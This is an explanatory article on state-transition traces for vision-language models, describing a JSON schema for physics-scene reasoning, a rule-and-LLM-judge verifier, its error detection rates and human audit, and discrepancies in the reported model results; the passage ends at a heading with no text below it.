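# State-transition traces for vision-language models: separating initial state, transition, resulting state and answer to detect unfaithful reasoning

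## What is a state-transition trace, and why ask a model for one?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. People use VLMs to read charts, solve physics problems from diagrams and tell a robot's planning software what its camera shows. A state-transition trace is an output in which the model gives its final answer and also describes, in separate fields, the scene at the start (the initial state), the change that takes place (the transition) and the scene that results (the resulting state). The format comes from Emmanuelle Bourigault's *World Models in Words* (2026), a University of Oxford paper on questions about physical scenes. The format is meant to expose correct answers that come with a wrong account of the picture.

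Researchers normally grade a VLM on its final answer alone. Each test item has an image, a question and a correct, or gold, answer, which a program compares with the model's answer. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual rule as an exact match or, for numbers, a match within some tolerance. The protocol of *See2Think* (2026), a test of models that reason with images, first standardizes case, spacing, punctuation and units. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, scores answers in free prose, with instructions to accept equivalent wording but to be strict about counts and directions. This scoring takes few resources and suits almost any task, but it reduces everything the model wrote to a single mark of right or wrong.

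A mark for the final answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned correctly. Suppose a picture shows two carts about to collide, and the question is which one will move faster afterwards. A model can get full marks even if it confuses the two carts or reads an arrow backwards. It can also get full marks by guessing, or after predicting that a push to the right slows a cart already rolling right, which is physically impossible.

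In a real case from *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026), the model LLaVA-v1.6-7B was asked which of three Xbox consoles in an image was the smallest. It correctly chose the middle one, but its reasoning described that console as larger than the others. *RPTS* (2025), which also proposes scoring the reasoning as well as the answer, calls this "right answers for wrong reasons".

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six widely used visual benchmarks and tested four leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on the questions alone. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

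Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. A model that gives the wrong sum for two values in a chart may have misread the values or added them incorrectly. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found many failures that neither explanation covers, because the same model could read both values when asked for them and add them when given them.

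Answer accuracy is still some guide to the quality of reasoning on average. In *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), a study of science and mathematics problems with images, solutions that reached the right answer consistently scored higher on their steps than other solutions. But the score for the answer alone can't show whether a particular solution was sound or lucky.

### The fields, and a block on a slope

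Ordinary scoring treats a VLM as a function from an image I and a question q to an answer a. Bourigault asks for more:

(I, q) → (s₀, Δs, s₁, a)

Here s₀ is the initial state, Δs is the transition, s₁ is the resulting state, and a is the answer. A fuller version adds a short derivation r before the answer. The model writes the trace in JSON, a text format of named keys and values that a program can read. The JSON must follow a schema, which is a fixed list of fields and their types.

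The initial state, stored under the key `state_0`, lists the objects with their attributes, the relations between them ("on", "contact"), the forces with their directions and sizes, and any other variables. Bourigault wants it to include only what the question requires, not everything in view. The model also lists its assumptions there, because physics problems depend on conditions that pictures don't show, such as a perfectly elastic collision.

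Under `transition`, the model names a physical rule, gives its effect in words or symbols, adds an equation if there is one, and cites its evidence. A visible fact or a stated assumption should support every transition. `state_1` contains the predicted change and the new values of any variables. `derivation` follows, with one to three sentences of reasoning. The formal definition makes it optional for numeric and symbolic questions, but the prompt requests it anyway. The last key, `answer`, contains a value, a unit and a one-sentence explanation.

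Take a diagram of a 2 kg block on a frictionless slope at 30° to the horizontal. The question asks for the size of the block's acceleration. Bourigault offers "a = g sin θ down the slope" as a sample transition, and a complete trace built around it could look like this:

| Field | JSON key | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, s₀ | `state_0` | Objects: block (2 kg), slope (30°). Relation: block on slope. Forces on the block: gravity, 19.6 N straight down; normal force, 17.0 N, at right angles to the slope and away from it. Variables: θ = 30°, g = 9.8 m/s². Assumption: no friction. |
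| Transition, Δs | `transition` | Rule: Newton's second law. Effect: the block accelerates down the slope. Equation: a = g sin θ down the slope. Evidence: gravity acts on the block; nothing opposes motion along the slope. |
| Resulting state, s₁ | `state_1` | Predicted change: the block gains speed down the slope. New variable: acceleration = 4.9 m/s². |
| Derivation, r | `derivation` | The part of gravity that acts along the slope is mg sin θ. Dividing by m gives 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9. |
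| Answer, a | `answer` | Value: 4.9. Unit: m/s². Explanation: only the part of gravity along the slope accelerates the block. |

The resulting state is whatever follows from the transition. In this example, that is a constant acceleration, not a snapshot of a later moment. The figure 4.9 appears in both `state_1` and `answer`, which is useful because it makes a mismatch easy to see. If the answer were 9.8, the acceleration of a block in free fall, anyone could see that it conflicts with `state_1` without knowing any mechanics.

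A different error would not change the answer. Suppose the model wrote in the transition field that the block accelerates *up* the slope at 4.9 m/s². The question asks only for a magnitude, so the answer would still match the gold answer and an ordinary benchmark would count it as correct.

The assumptions list matters for a similar reason. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the same block accelerates at about 3.2 m/s². If a diagram doesn't specify friction and a model answers 3.2, the list shows whether the model assumed friction or made a mistake.

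Computer scientists have long described a change by what is true before and after it. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented a planning program that searches for a sequence of operators to turn an initial "world model" into one where the goal holds. In classical planning, each action has preconditions and effects. Program verification, which aims to prove that software does what it should, has used the same form since the late 1960s, with statements like "if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes."

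Later work applied the idea to language models. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the output of Python programs by writing each line in a "scratchpad" as it runs, followed by the variables' values in JSON. Running the program gave them a correct trace for comparison. Such scratchpads preserve the state from step to step, but, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they do not themselves constrain or validate the moves between states. For images, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-CoT*, trained a VLM to write four tagged stages: a summary of the task, a caption of the relevant parts of the image, reasoning, and a conclusion. They aimed to improve answers, and the average score over six benchmarks rose by 5.8% relative to the base model. The stages contain ordinary prose, though, and no tag separates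 the scene before a change from the scene after it. Bourigault's schema applies the planner's before-and-after form to the VLM's staged output, and makes the description itself the target of grading.

### Why have the model commit to a scene?

Bourigault argues that the model's text matters because people and programs use it. A student who asks a VLM tutor about the block on the slope reads the explanation as well as the number. If the explanation has the normal force pointing into the slope, the student learns incorrect physics even though the answer is correct. A planner or simulator may take the stated scene as its input.

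*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that work this way with VLMs that choose actions directly. In the systems with a separate planner, the VLM answers yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether the agent is holding a bowl, and a conventional planning program computes a series of actions from those answers. The VLM then checks the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. On a task of stacking coloured blocks, where the models could read the scene accurately, these systems solved 46% of the problems and the VLMs that chose actions directly solved 9%. In a simulated household, the systems with a planner solved 5%, compared with 34% for direct choice. There the robot could see only part of the scene, and mistakes in the VLM's answers compounded. The planner was the same in both settings, so its plans depended on how accurately the VLM described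 the scene.

A trace is also easier to check than free-form reasoning (also called chain of thought), which is step-by-step text with no required fields. In free-form reasoning, the direction of a force may appear anywhere in the text, appear twice with different values, or be missing. A trace should list it under `forces`, next to the name of the object the force acts on, so a program can look it up and compare it with the gold state. The gold state is the correct description of the scene, which the makers of the test know because they generated the scene from chosen values. Wang and colleagues similarly chose a structured format for their own tests because free-form descriptions of an image are hard to score exactly for a particular question. Separate fields can also be scored separately, so a model can get credit for reading the slope correctly even when it applies the wrong law to it.

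How much a bad trace matters depends on who uses the output. It matters most when software acts on the stated scene, because a false entry in `state_0` can then directly cause a wrong action. For someone who only wants the letter of the right option, a bad trace does no immediate harm, though it is a reason to trust the next answer less. Bourigault goes further and denies that such a trace is a harmless formatting error. Across seven models, between 18% and 42% of the correct answers came with a trace that failed the checks of Bourigault's verifier, a program that marks each field valid, invalid or undecided.

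Reading the trace cannot replace those checks. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images, the models often described them anyway, and the descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real pictures. A fluent and detailed `state_0` is therefore no evidence of grounding, which means that the trace's description matches the image. To check grounding, someone has to compare `state_0` with the image or with the gold state.

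### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

"Faithfulness" is one of the error labels that Bourigault's verifier can attach to a trace, but researchers use the word for two different properties, which often causes confusion. Bourigault applies the label when the final answer contradicts the trace, as when the trace implies option C and the answer is B. This use concerns trace–answer consistency, which means that the final answer is the one the stated trace implies, whether or not either is correct. Other researchers mean causal faithfulness. A model's reasoning is causally faithful if it produced the answer, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer accordingly.

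Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) illustrate this difference with a toy experiment in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained small models on two-step arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. Given 2 × 9 − 19, the correct middle step is 18 − 19 and the correct answer is 96. A model may compute the answer from the middle step, or it may compute it directly from the original expression and write the middle step without using it. The text is the same either way, so to tell the two apart, the experimenter overwrites the 18 with another number, such as 50. A model that uses the middle step then answers 31, while one that doesn't still answers 96.

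The same test works for the block on the slope. A VLM might recognise the textbook problem, recall the answer of 4.9 m/s² and then fill in the other fields to match. Its trace would be flawless and agree with its answer. Only an intervention could distinguish it from a model that used the fields to work out the answer. Changing the angle in the trace to 45° should change the second model's answer to about 6.9 m/s².

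Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, therefore count a model's reasoning as faithful only if it passes both kinds of test, since consistency alone does not establish that the reasoning produced the answer. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, reach the same view for driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. They prove that if each step of the text determines the next, all the way to the steering, then the steps must agree with one another, assuming a perfect checker. A contradiction is therefore evidence against this causal chain, but agreement does not establish it, because a driving model can write a consistent account and still compute its path without using the text.

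Bourigault's paper treats the trace as an output that outsiders can audit, and disclaims any insight into the model's internal computation. If a model writes that the net force on an object points right and that the object accelerates left, those two statements conflict, whatever happened inside the model.

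## How does a program find a contradiction between the fields?

Bourigault's verifier combines hand-written rules with an LLM judge that reads the same trace. The rules run in three stages, checking the form of the trace, then the initial state, then the transition together with the resulting state and the answer. They compare entries in the trace with one another, with some general facts of physics and, where one exists, with the gold state. None of them uses the image.

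### The rules, in order

The schema check confirms that the required keys are present and hold the right type of data. Each object needs a name, and each force needs a name, a target and a direction. Each relation must come from a fixed list of 14 spatial relations, and the trace must belong to one of 17 problem families, such as `inclined_plane` or `collision`. If a trace fails this check, the program skips the remaining ones.

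Five checks on `state_0` follow:

1. Every force must act on something in the list of objects, and every relation must connect things in that list. The program lets generic words like "ground" and "incline" through, and it accepts near matches between names.
2. Two objects can't stand in contradictory relations. There are six forbidden pairs, including "above" with "below" and "contact" with "separated".
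3. Numbers must be physically possible. Mass can't be negative, temperature can't go below −273.15 and speed can't exceed 3 × 10⁸, the speed of light in metres per second. The program recognises 20 patterns of variable name.
4. Gravity must point down, and a normal force (the push of a surface on an object) must not point into the surface.
5. If there is a gold state, each variable must be within 1% of its gold value.

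The last of these is stricter than it looks. If the gold value of g is 9.8 m/s², a model that uses 9.81 passes, but a model that uses the schoolbook value of 10 is 2% off and fails.

Six checks cover the transition and what comes after it:

1. The name of the physical rule must contain a keyword that suits the family of problem. For slopes, the keywords are "newton", "second law", "incline", "force" and "component".
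2. The direction of the net or applied force in `state_0` must agree with the direction of the effect in `transition`.
3. The direction of that effect must agree with the predicted change in `state_1`.
4. Words about time must be in the right place. "Post-collision" doesn't belong in `state_0`, nor "pre-collision" in `state_1`.
5. The equation must have balanced parentheses. It must also be free of "perturbation markers", apparently text left behind by the program that plants errors in test traces.
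6. If the answer is a number, the program divides it by the new value in `state_1`. A ratio above 100 or below 0.01 counts as a contradiction.

Bourigault acknowledges that these tests are shallow. The keyword check accepts any rule about a slope that contains the word "force", even if the rule is wrong. It would reject "conservation of energy", which is a valid way to find a block's speed at the bottom.

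The verifier abstains, marking a field undecided, when the scene leaves something open that the verdict depends on, such as friction, elasticity or which direction counts as positive. An invalid field gets one or more of nine labels. Bourigault's planted errors show what most of them mean:

| Label | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Object | A force acts on the wrong object |
| Relation | "Contact" becomes "separated" |
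| Force | A force points the opposite way |
| State | Apparently, other errors in the description of the scene |
| Transition | The law comes from another kind of problem, or the effect has the wrong sign |
| Temporal | The scenes before and after the change swap places |
| Intervention | Presumably, a wrong prediction of what happens if someone alters the scene |
| Unit/scale | Metres become centimetres |
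| Faithfulness | The answer doesn't match the trace |

### Which errors need a gold state?

Only one of the eleven content checks uses the gold state. The other ten work on any trace, including one about an unannotated photograph. But they can find an error only if two entries in the trace conflict or the trace describes something physically impossible, so they miss a coherent description of the wrong scene.

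For the block on the slope, the correct acceleration is 4.9 m/s². The table gives an example of each way the trace and the answer can be right or wrong.

| | Right answer (4.9) | Wrong answer (8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right trace** | There is no error to find. | `state_1` has 4.9. Comparing it with the answer exposes the error, and so does the gold answer. |
| **Wrong trace, fields conflict** | `transition` has the block accelerating up the slope, and `state_1` has it gaining speed down the slope. Comparing the two fields exposes the error. | The equation is g sin θ, but `state_1` and the answer both have 8.5. Recomputing the equation exposes the error, and so does the gold answer. |
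| **Wrong trace, fields agree** | The model reads the mass as 3 kg instead of 2 kg. Every force is too large, but mass cancels out of the acceleration. Only the gold state exposes the error. | The model reads the angle as 60° and calculates correctly from there. The gold answer shows that the result is wrong, and the gold state shows why. |

The 3 kg block is the hardest case to check without a gold state, because gravity (29.4 N) and the normal force (25.5 N) are consistent with each other and with the stated mass, and the answer is correct.

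A wrong solution can contain no false equations for a program to find. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured how often this happens in text-only maths problems, using LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. In 67.1% of the wrong solutions, every equation was true. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied the 16 eggs by the three eaten, subtracted three and then four, and doubled the result. The arithmetic was correct, but the answer was $82 instead of $18.

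Hegde's detector checked for false equations, unused quantities and unexplained numbers, and it did not flag this solution. It flagged only 12% of the solutions that correctly carried out a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions. A stronger model would make a different mix of mistakes, so the 67.1% may not hold for current VLMs. The detector's limitation still applies to them, because comparing a trace with itself cannot reveal a fact that the trace leaves out.

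A conflict between two fields doesn't show which one is wrong. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) makes the same point about earlier tests that ask a VLM related questions about the same picture and check whether its answers agree. With a gold state, the checker can find the error by comparing each field with the truth.

Bourigault has exact gold states for the 200 computer-generated scenes. For questions from existing datasets, the gold states come from the datasets' own annotations. Even with a gold state, the rule compares only variable values, so if two carts differ only in colour and the model swaps the colours throughout, every number still matches and the trace passes.

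### The cosine slip

Suppose a model fills in the slope trace correctly, with 4.9 m/s² in `state_1`, but then answers 8.5 m/s². Using cosine instead of sine gives this answer, since 9.8 × cos 30° is about 8.5.

The trace passes the schema check because its form is right, and it passes all five state checks because `state_0` is correct. It passes the keyword check because "Newton's second law" contains a keyword for slopes, and the parenthesis check because the equation has no parentheses. The last check divides 8.5 by 4.9 and gets 1.7, which is within the allowed range of 0.01 to 100. The rules therefore accept a trace whose answer contradicts its resulting state.

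The answer would get the faithfulness label only if it were above 490 m/s² or below 0.049 m/s². The free-fall value of 9.8 m/s² also passes. Even confusing metres with centimetres can go undetected, because it gives a ratio of exactly 100 and the rule requires more than that. The wide limit prevents false alarms when `state_1` and the answer give different quantities, such as a speed and an acceleration, but it also means the rule can catch only very large errors.

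A stricter program would do the calculation itself. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that does this for text problems. A language model first translates free-form reasoning into steps that a computer can run. For each calculation, the verifier takes the values from the state before the step, evaluates the expression and compares the result with the value stated in the step. An LLM judge checks only what the program can't calculate, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

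The slope trace already contains enough information for such a check. `state_0` gives g = 9.8 and θ = 30°, and `transition` gives "a = g sin θ", so a program could calculate 4.9 and reject any other value in `state_1`. It could then compare the answer with that value, using the same 1% tolerance that Bourigault uses for the gold comparison. Bourigault recomputed the values in the generated scenes before releasing them, but the verifier's rules don't recompute the values in a model's trace.

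Recomputing also can't detect a wrong formula that the model applies consistently. If the model writes "a = g cos θ" in the transition and 8.5 in both `state_1` and `answer`, the arithmetic is correct and all the fields agree. This is the same kind of error as Hegde's wrong plan. To detect it, a checker needs the gold answer or enough physics to determine which component of gravity acts along the slope.

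### Directions in words

Two of the transition checks treat "right", "upward", "forward", "increases" and "accelerates" as positive, and "left", "downward", "backward", "decreases" and "decelerates" as negative. This confuses which way something points with whether a quantity is growing.

When a ball falls, the net force is downward, which is negative, and the ball's speed increases, which is positive. The signs disagree, so the rule reports an error even though the physics is right. The rule can also miss a real contradiction, such as Bourigault's example of a net force to the right on an object that accelerates left. "Accelerates" is positive and "left" is negative, so the outcome depends on which word the program uses.

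For the slope, the rule counts both "accelerates up the slope" and "accelerates down the slope" as positive because of the verb, and neither "up" nor "down" is on its lists. The table's example of a block accelerating uphill therefore passes, even though the conflict is visible without a gold state.

A fixed vocabulary for directions, like the one the schema already has for relations, would remove much of this trouble. For their driving models, Foutter and colleagues instead train a separate model, called a critic, to estimate the probability that two parts of a trace agree. They warn that a badly calibrated critic can push training towards a spurious idea of consistency.

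### What stayed the same?

Better matching wouldn't close another gap, which is in the schema itself: the model doesn't have to list in `state_1` what stayed the same.

Researchers in logic-based AI have known this difficulty as the frame problem since 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, these rules don't establish that it is still blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour. Adding a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged would take almost M × N extra rules for M actions and N properties. It is more practical to assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed.

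A trace checker also has to choose a convention for facts that a state omits. Suppose a 1 kg cart moving at 2 m/s hits an identical cart at rest in a perfectly elastic collision. The first cart stops and the second moves off at 2 m/s, but the model writes only "first cart: 0 m/s" in `state_1`. If the checker assumes that omitted facts stay the same, the second cart is still at rest, momentum is not conserved and the trace is wrong. If it treats omitted facts as unknown, the trace is incomplete but contains no error. Bourigault's rules adopt neither convention, and none of them would flag the missing cart.

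### How many planted errors do the rules find?

Bourigault tested the rules by planting errors in valid traces. A program makes exactly one change to a trace, such as reversing a force or changing the answer. It can make 25 types of change, and Bourigault set aside ten as "held-out" types to test whether the checking and training methods work on unfamiliar errors. In the tests for Claude Opus 4.7, the rules alone detected 45% of the planted errors from the 15 "seen" types and 17% of those from the held-out types.

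These rates are below Bourigault's target for the full verifier, which was to detect more than 60% of planted errors while raising false alarms on fewer than 5% of correct traces. The rules don't learn from examples, so the gap between 45% and 17% probably reflects which kinds of error their author had in mind.

By design, the rules cannot detect some planted errors, such as one that changes "contact" to "separated". The relation check looks for contradictory relations between the same objects, such as a block both touching the slope and separated from it. If the trace lists only one relation between two objects, and it is wrong, the check has nothing to compare it with.

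### Adding an LLM judge

The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4 by default, checks much of the content that the rules can't parse. It receives the question, the trace and, optionally, the gold answer. It returns a description of each field's errors, labels from the same list of nine, a verdict on whether the answer matches the trace, and a one-sentence reason. It also returns a confidence rating, and the verifier treats low confidence as an abstention. A judge of this kind can detect that 8.5 isn't 4.9, or that a falling ball should speed up. But the image isn't among its listed inputs, so it can also miss a trace that coherently describes the wrong scene.

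Bourigault then merges the two sets of results into an ensemble, which keeps every label from either part and fails a field if either part fails it. On 194 examples with four models, the rules alone produced 120 failure labels and the ensemble produced 813. The other 693, or 85%, came from the LLM judge alone, so the ensemble's reliability depends mostly on that judge.

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, compared rules and judges more directly, in a different domain. They asked language models to find memory errors in C and C++ code and to record their reasoning in fixed fields, which track when the program allocates, frees and uses each piece of memory. They then planted errors in these records and gave the records to a mostly rule-based checker and three LLM judges. The table shows the share of planted errors that each one caught and, in brackets, how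 often it raised a false alarm on records with a different kind of planted error. The ranges cover five classes of software bug.

| Planted error | Rules | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong state change | 100% (1–5%) | 0–50% (5–16%) | 62–91% (12–38%) | 100% (0–1%) |
| Verdict contradicts the record | 100% (0–2%) | 86–100% (0%) | 75–94% (4–10%) | 89–100% (14–19%) |
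| Missing step | 59–71% (0%) | 10–44% (2–11%) | 63–79% (19–35%) | 94–100% (0–1%) |

Rules work very well when the correct result is fixed in advance. For example, freeing memory must leave it freed, so a program can check this without interpreting anything else. The rules were weaker at detecting missing steps, and Mistral Large did much better at this. The three LLM judges differed so much that they can hardly be treated as a single method. GPT-4.1 missed at least half of the wrong state changes. It also reported a "hallucinated state transition" in a sound record, though neither the record nor the code contained the transition it described.

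The rules of Hu and colleagues have an advantage over Bourigault's because they apply to code. Code has an exact grammar, so a parser can list its variables and most of its memory operations, whereas no parser can list the contents of a photograph this way. The checker can compare a record with the parser's list, so no one has to write a gold state by hand.

When o4-mini served as the judge in *C2-Faith* (2026), it was best at catching planted errors that contained concrete mathematics, such as fractions and square roots. The wrong steps it accepted were more likely to contain procedural words like "let" and "substitute". If Claude Sonnet 4 behaves similarly, it will catch a wrong number in `state_1` more reliably than a plausible but false sentence under `evidence`.

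A judge may also rely on the final answer instead of checking the steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites evidence that judges tend to do this, and tests for it by corrupting the reasoning, leaving the correct answer in place, and seeing whether the judge still flags the reasoning. This is a serious problem here because the traces Bourigault most wants to catch have correct answers, and the judge may be given the gold answer.

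The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and the model with the best results in Bourigault's comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, both come from Anthropic. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of open-weight models in *Who Judges Matters*. Each family's judge favoured answers from its own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, compared with how the other judges treated the same answers. The study included no Claude models, and its judges chose between two answers instead of listing errors in one, so it doesn't show that Bourigault's ranking is biased. Repeating Bourigault's evaluation with a judge from another company would test for such a bias.

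### Does the verifier agree with people?

Bourigault checked the verifier against human judgement on 400 traces. Two annotators who knew introductory physics saw the image, question, gold answer and trace, but not the verifier's output. They marked each part of the trace correct, incorrect or ambiguous and labelled the errors. Fifty of the traces were known to be correct and served to check whether the annotators were paying attention. The two annotators' agreement was κ = 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

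| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 4.8% |
| Transition | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 6.5% |
| Faithfulness | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 2.1% |
| Unit/scale | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 11.3% |
| All audited | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 7.2% |

Precision is the share of the verifier's error labels that the annotators agreed with. Recall is the share of the annotators' error labels that the verifier also found, and F1 combines the two in a single score. The verifier did best on faithfulness, which requires only comparing the answer with the trace. The judge must account for much of that success, because the numeric rule can catch so little. The verifier did worst on units, where its F1 of 0.68 fell below the 0.70 that Bourigault requires of a label in the main results.

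In the audit, precision is higher than recall for every label, which doesn't support Bourigault's description of the ensemble as finding more errors but raising more false alarms. The overall precision and recall imply that the verifier flagged about 7% fewer errors than the annotators did. Its false alarms and misses therefore nearly cancel out in the total for this sample, though not for any individual trace.

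Bourigault deliberately included extra traces with rare labels in the sample and left out cases the annotators couldn't resolve. Precision could therefore be lower than 0.84 on an ordinary batch of traces, with its ambiguous cases left in.

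## How often does a right answer come with a trace that fails, and which step fails?

Bourigault tested seven VLMs on two sets of questions. A program generated one set of 200 scenes from templates, choosing the masses, angles and other values and drawing a diagram for each scene. The scenes cover 17 families of introductory physics, from slopes, pulleys and collisions to circuits and lenses, with 10 to 14 scenes per family. The program also wrote a gold trace for each scene. Nineteen gold traces failed a strict schema check until a script fixed their field names and units, so a trace can fail on form even when its physics is right.

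Bourigault converted the other 194 questions from three existing datasets: physical-science questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science problems; questions about colliding objects from CLEVRER, which uses short videos; and physics problems from MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. These images are more natural than the generated diagrams, but the gold states are less certain because they come from annotations other researchers made for other purposes.

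Four of the models are closed and available only through their makers' services. These are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Bourigault ran the three open models directly. These are InternVL3-78B and the 72- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Each closed model answered 194 questions and each open model 244, so comparisons between the two groups rest on partly different questions. Bourigault describes the 194 questions in one place as the converted ones and in another as a mixture that includes generated scenes.

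Newer models have replaced all seven. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well VLMs read scientific figures, already used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its LLM judge.

### The hidden inconsistency rate

Bourigault's main measure is the hidden inconsistency rate, the share of correct answers whose trace fails verification:

hidden inconsistency rate = (correct answers with a failing trace) / (all correct answers)

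The trace failure rate here covers only correct answers, since an ordinary benchmark already catches wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.7 answered about 147 of 194 questions correctly (76%), and the trace failed for about 27 of those correct answers (18%).

| Model | Correct answer | Correct initial state | Correct transition | Answer matches trace | Hidden inconsistency rate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
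| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 81% | 68% | 91% | 18% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 77% | 61% | 88% | 24% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 68% | 49% | 83% | 31% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 65% | 47% | 82% | 33% | 21.7% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 63% | 44% | 80% | 34% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 55% | 38% | 78% | 35% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 46% | 30% | 72% | 42% | 28.6% |

The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 42% of the questions correctly, but 42% of those correct answers had failing traces. So it gave a correct answer with a sound trace on only about 24% of the questions.

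The last column isn't in Bourigault's paper, but it follows from two of the others. Out of every 100 questions, Opus gave 76 correct answers and 68 correct transitions. Even if all 68 correct transitions went with correct answers, 8 correct answers would be left with a wrong transition, and a trace with a wrong transition fails. At least 8 of the 76 correct answers, or 10.5%, must therefore have a failing trace. In general, if A is the share of correct answers and T the share of correct transitions, at least A − T of the questions have a correct answer with a wrong transition, so

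hidden inconsistency rate ≥ (A − T) / A

For GPT-4o this gives (63 − 49) / 63, or 22%. This floor requires only two totals and no assumption about which traces go with which answers, but it still relies on the verifier's judgement of the transitions.

Apart from the floor, every column in the table ranks the seven models in the same order, so the traces add nothing to the answers for identifying the best model. Barrios and Jin got a different result with 20 models when they compared the steps each model wrote with a reference list. GPT-5 had the highest answer accuracy, 58%, but its steps scored 0.61 out of 1, while Gemma3-4B, a small model with 29% accuracy, scored 0.62. Length explains some of this. GPT-5 wrote about five steps per question while the reference lists averaged nearly twelve, and a model loses marks for missing steps even if everything it writes is true. Bourigault's schema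 gives every model the same fields to fill, so brevity should matter less.

The differences between neighbouring models in Bourigault's table are also less certain than they look. Bourigault gives 95% confidence intervals of no more than ±2.5 points for all these figures, and says they come from resampling the test questions. With 194 questions, the margin on Opus's accuracy should be

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 194) ≈ 0.06

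or about ±6 points. A margin of ±2.5 points would take roughly 1,100 questions. The hidden inconsistency rate uses only the correct answers, so it rests on even fewer cases. Its margin is about ±6 points for Opus and ±10 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The difference between those two models, 18% against 42%, is still much too large to be chance. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.5 could be, and so could the differences among the four models between 31% and 35%.

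### Which verdicts went into the table?

The main table conflicts with the paper's appendix, and this is a bigger problem than sampling error. The appendix gives the share of valid traces for the four closed models under the ensemble of rules and LLM judge. The highest share on any source is 36.3%, for the generated scenes.

The main table implies a higher share of passing traces. Opus answered 76% of the questions correctly, and 82% of those answers had a passing trace, so 62% of all its questions had both a correct answer and a passing trace. The same calculation gives 55% for GPT-5.5, 43% for GPT-4o and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. On average, at least 48.6% of the four models' traces passed, and any valid traces with wrong answers would raise that number. The average could not be this high if the share were 36.3% or less for every source.

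The rules alone don't match the table either. They produced 120 failure labels for the four models' 776 traces, but the transition column implies about 357 failed transitions. Traces that failed the schema check may not have received a label, which could explain part of the gap.

The result depends heavily on the verifier. The floor formula also works with the share of valid traces in place of the share of correct transitions, so the appendix figures give a minimum rate for the ensemble on each source.

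| Source | Correct answers | Valid traces (ensemble) | Lowest possible hidden inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes | 79.1% | 36.3% | 54% |
| ScienceQA | 88.6% | 25.8% | 71% |
| MathVista | 50.4% | 19.5% | 61% |
| CLEVRER | 19.2% | 24.6% | 0% |

Under the ensemble, more than half of these models' correct answers on the generated scenes came with a failing trace, compared with a pooled rate of 26% for the same four models in the main table. The ensemble's higher figures aren't obviously false alarms, since the verifier's precision was 84% in the human audit, which Bourigault presents as a test of the ensemble. Bourigault has released the raw outputs and the verifier's labels, so another researcher could resolve the discrepancy by recomputing the table under each version of the verifier. Until then, the range of 18% to 42% is best read as the result of one unspecified standard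 of strictness.

### Other images

Generated diagrams have a uniform style, so a model might do well or badly on them for reasons that have little to do with physics. Bourigault therefore compared the generated scenes with the converted questions. Averaged over all seven models, 51% of traces were valid on the generated scenes, 44% on external physics questions and 43% on external science diagrams. Bourigault describes the overall drop as 5 to 8 points.

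Ranking the models by trace validity gave mostly the same order on the physics questions and science diagrams as on the generated scenes. The rank correlation with the generated scenes was 0.89 for the physics questions and 0.82 for the science diagrams, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. With seven models, correlations that high would rarely arise by chance.

The results in the appendix are less favourable here too. For the four closed models under the ensemble, validity was 10 to 17 points lower on the three external sources than on the generated scenes. Bourigault argues that traces are the more robust measure when the kind of image changes, because on CLEVRER the ranking by traces changed less (a correlation of 0.63) than the ranking by answers (0.20). On MathVista, however, the ranking by traces changed (0.63) while the ranking by answers stayed the same (1.00).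 Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so neither result is strong evidence.

The conflict over the verifier appears again in the averages. If the four closed models had 36.3% valid traces on the generated scenes and all seven models averaged 51%, the three open models would have to average about 71%. But none of those three got more than 47% of its transitions right overall.

### What later studies have found

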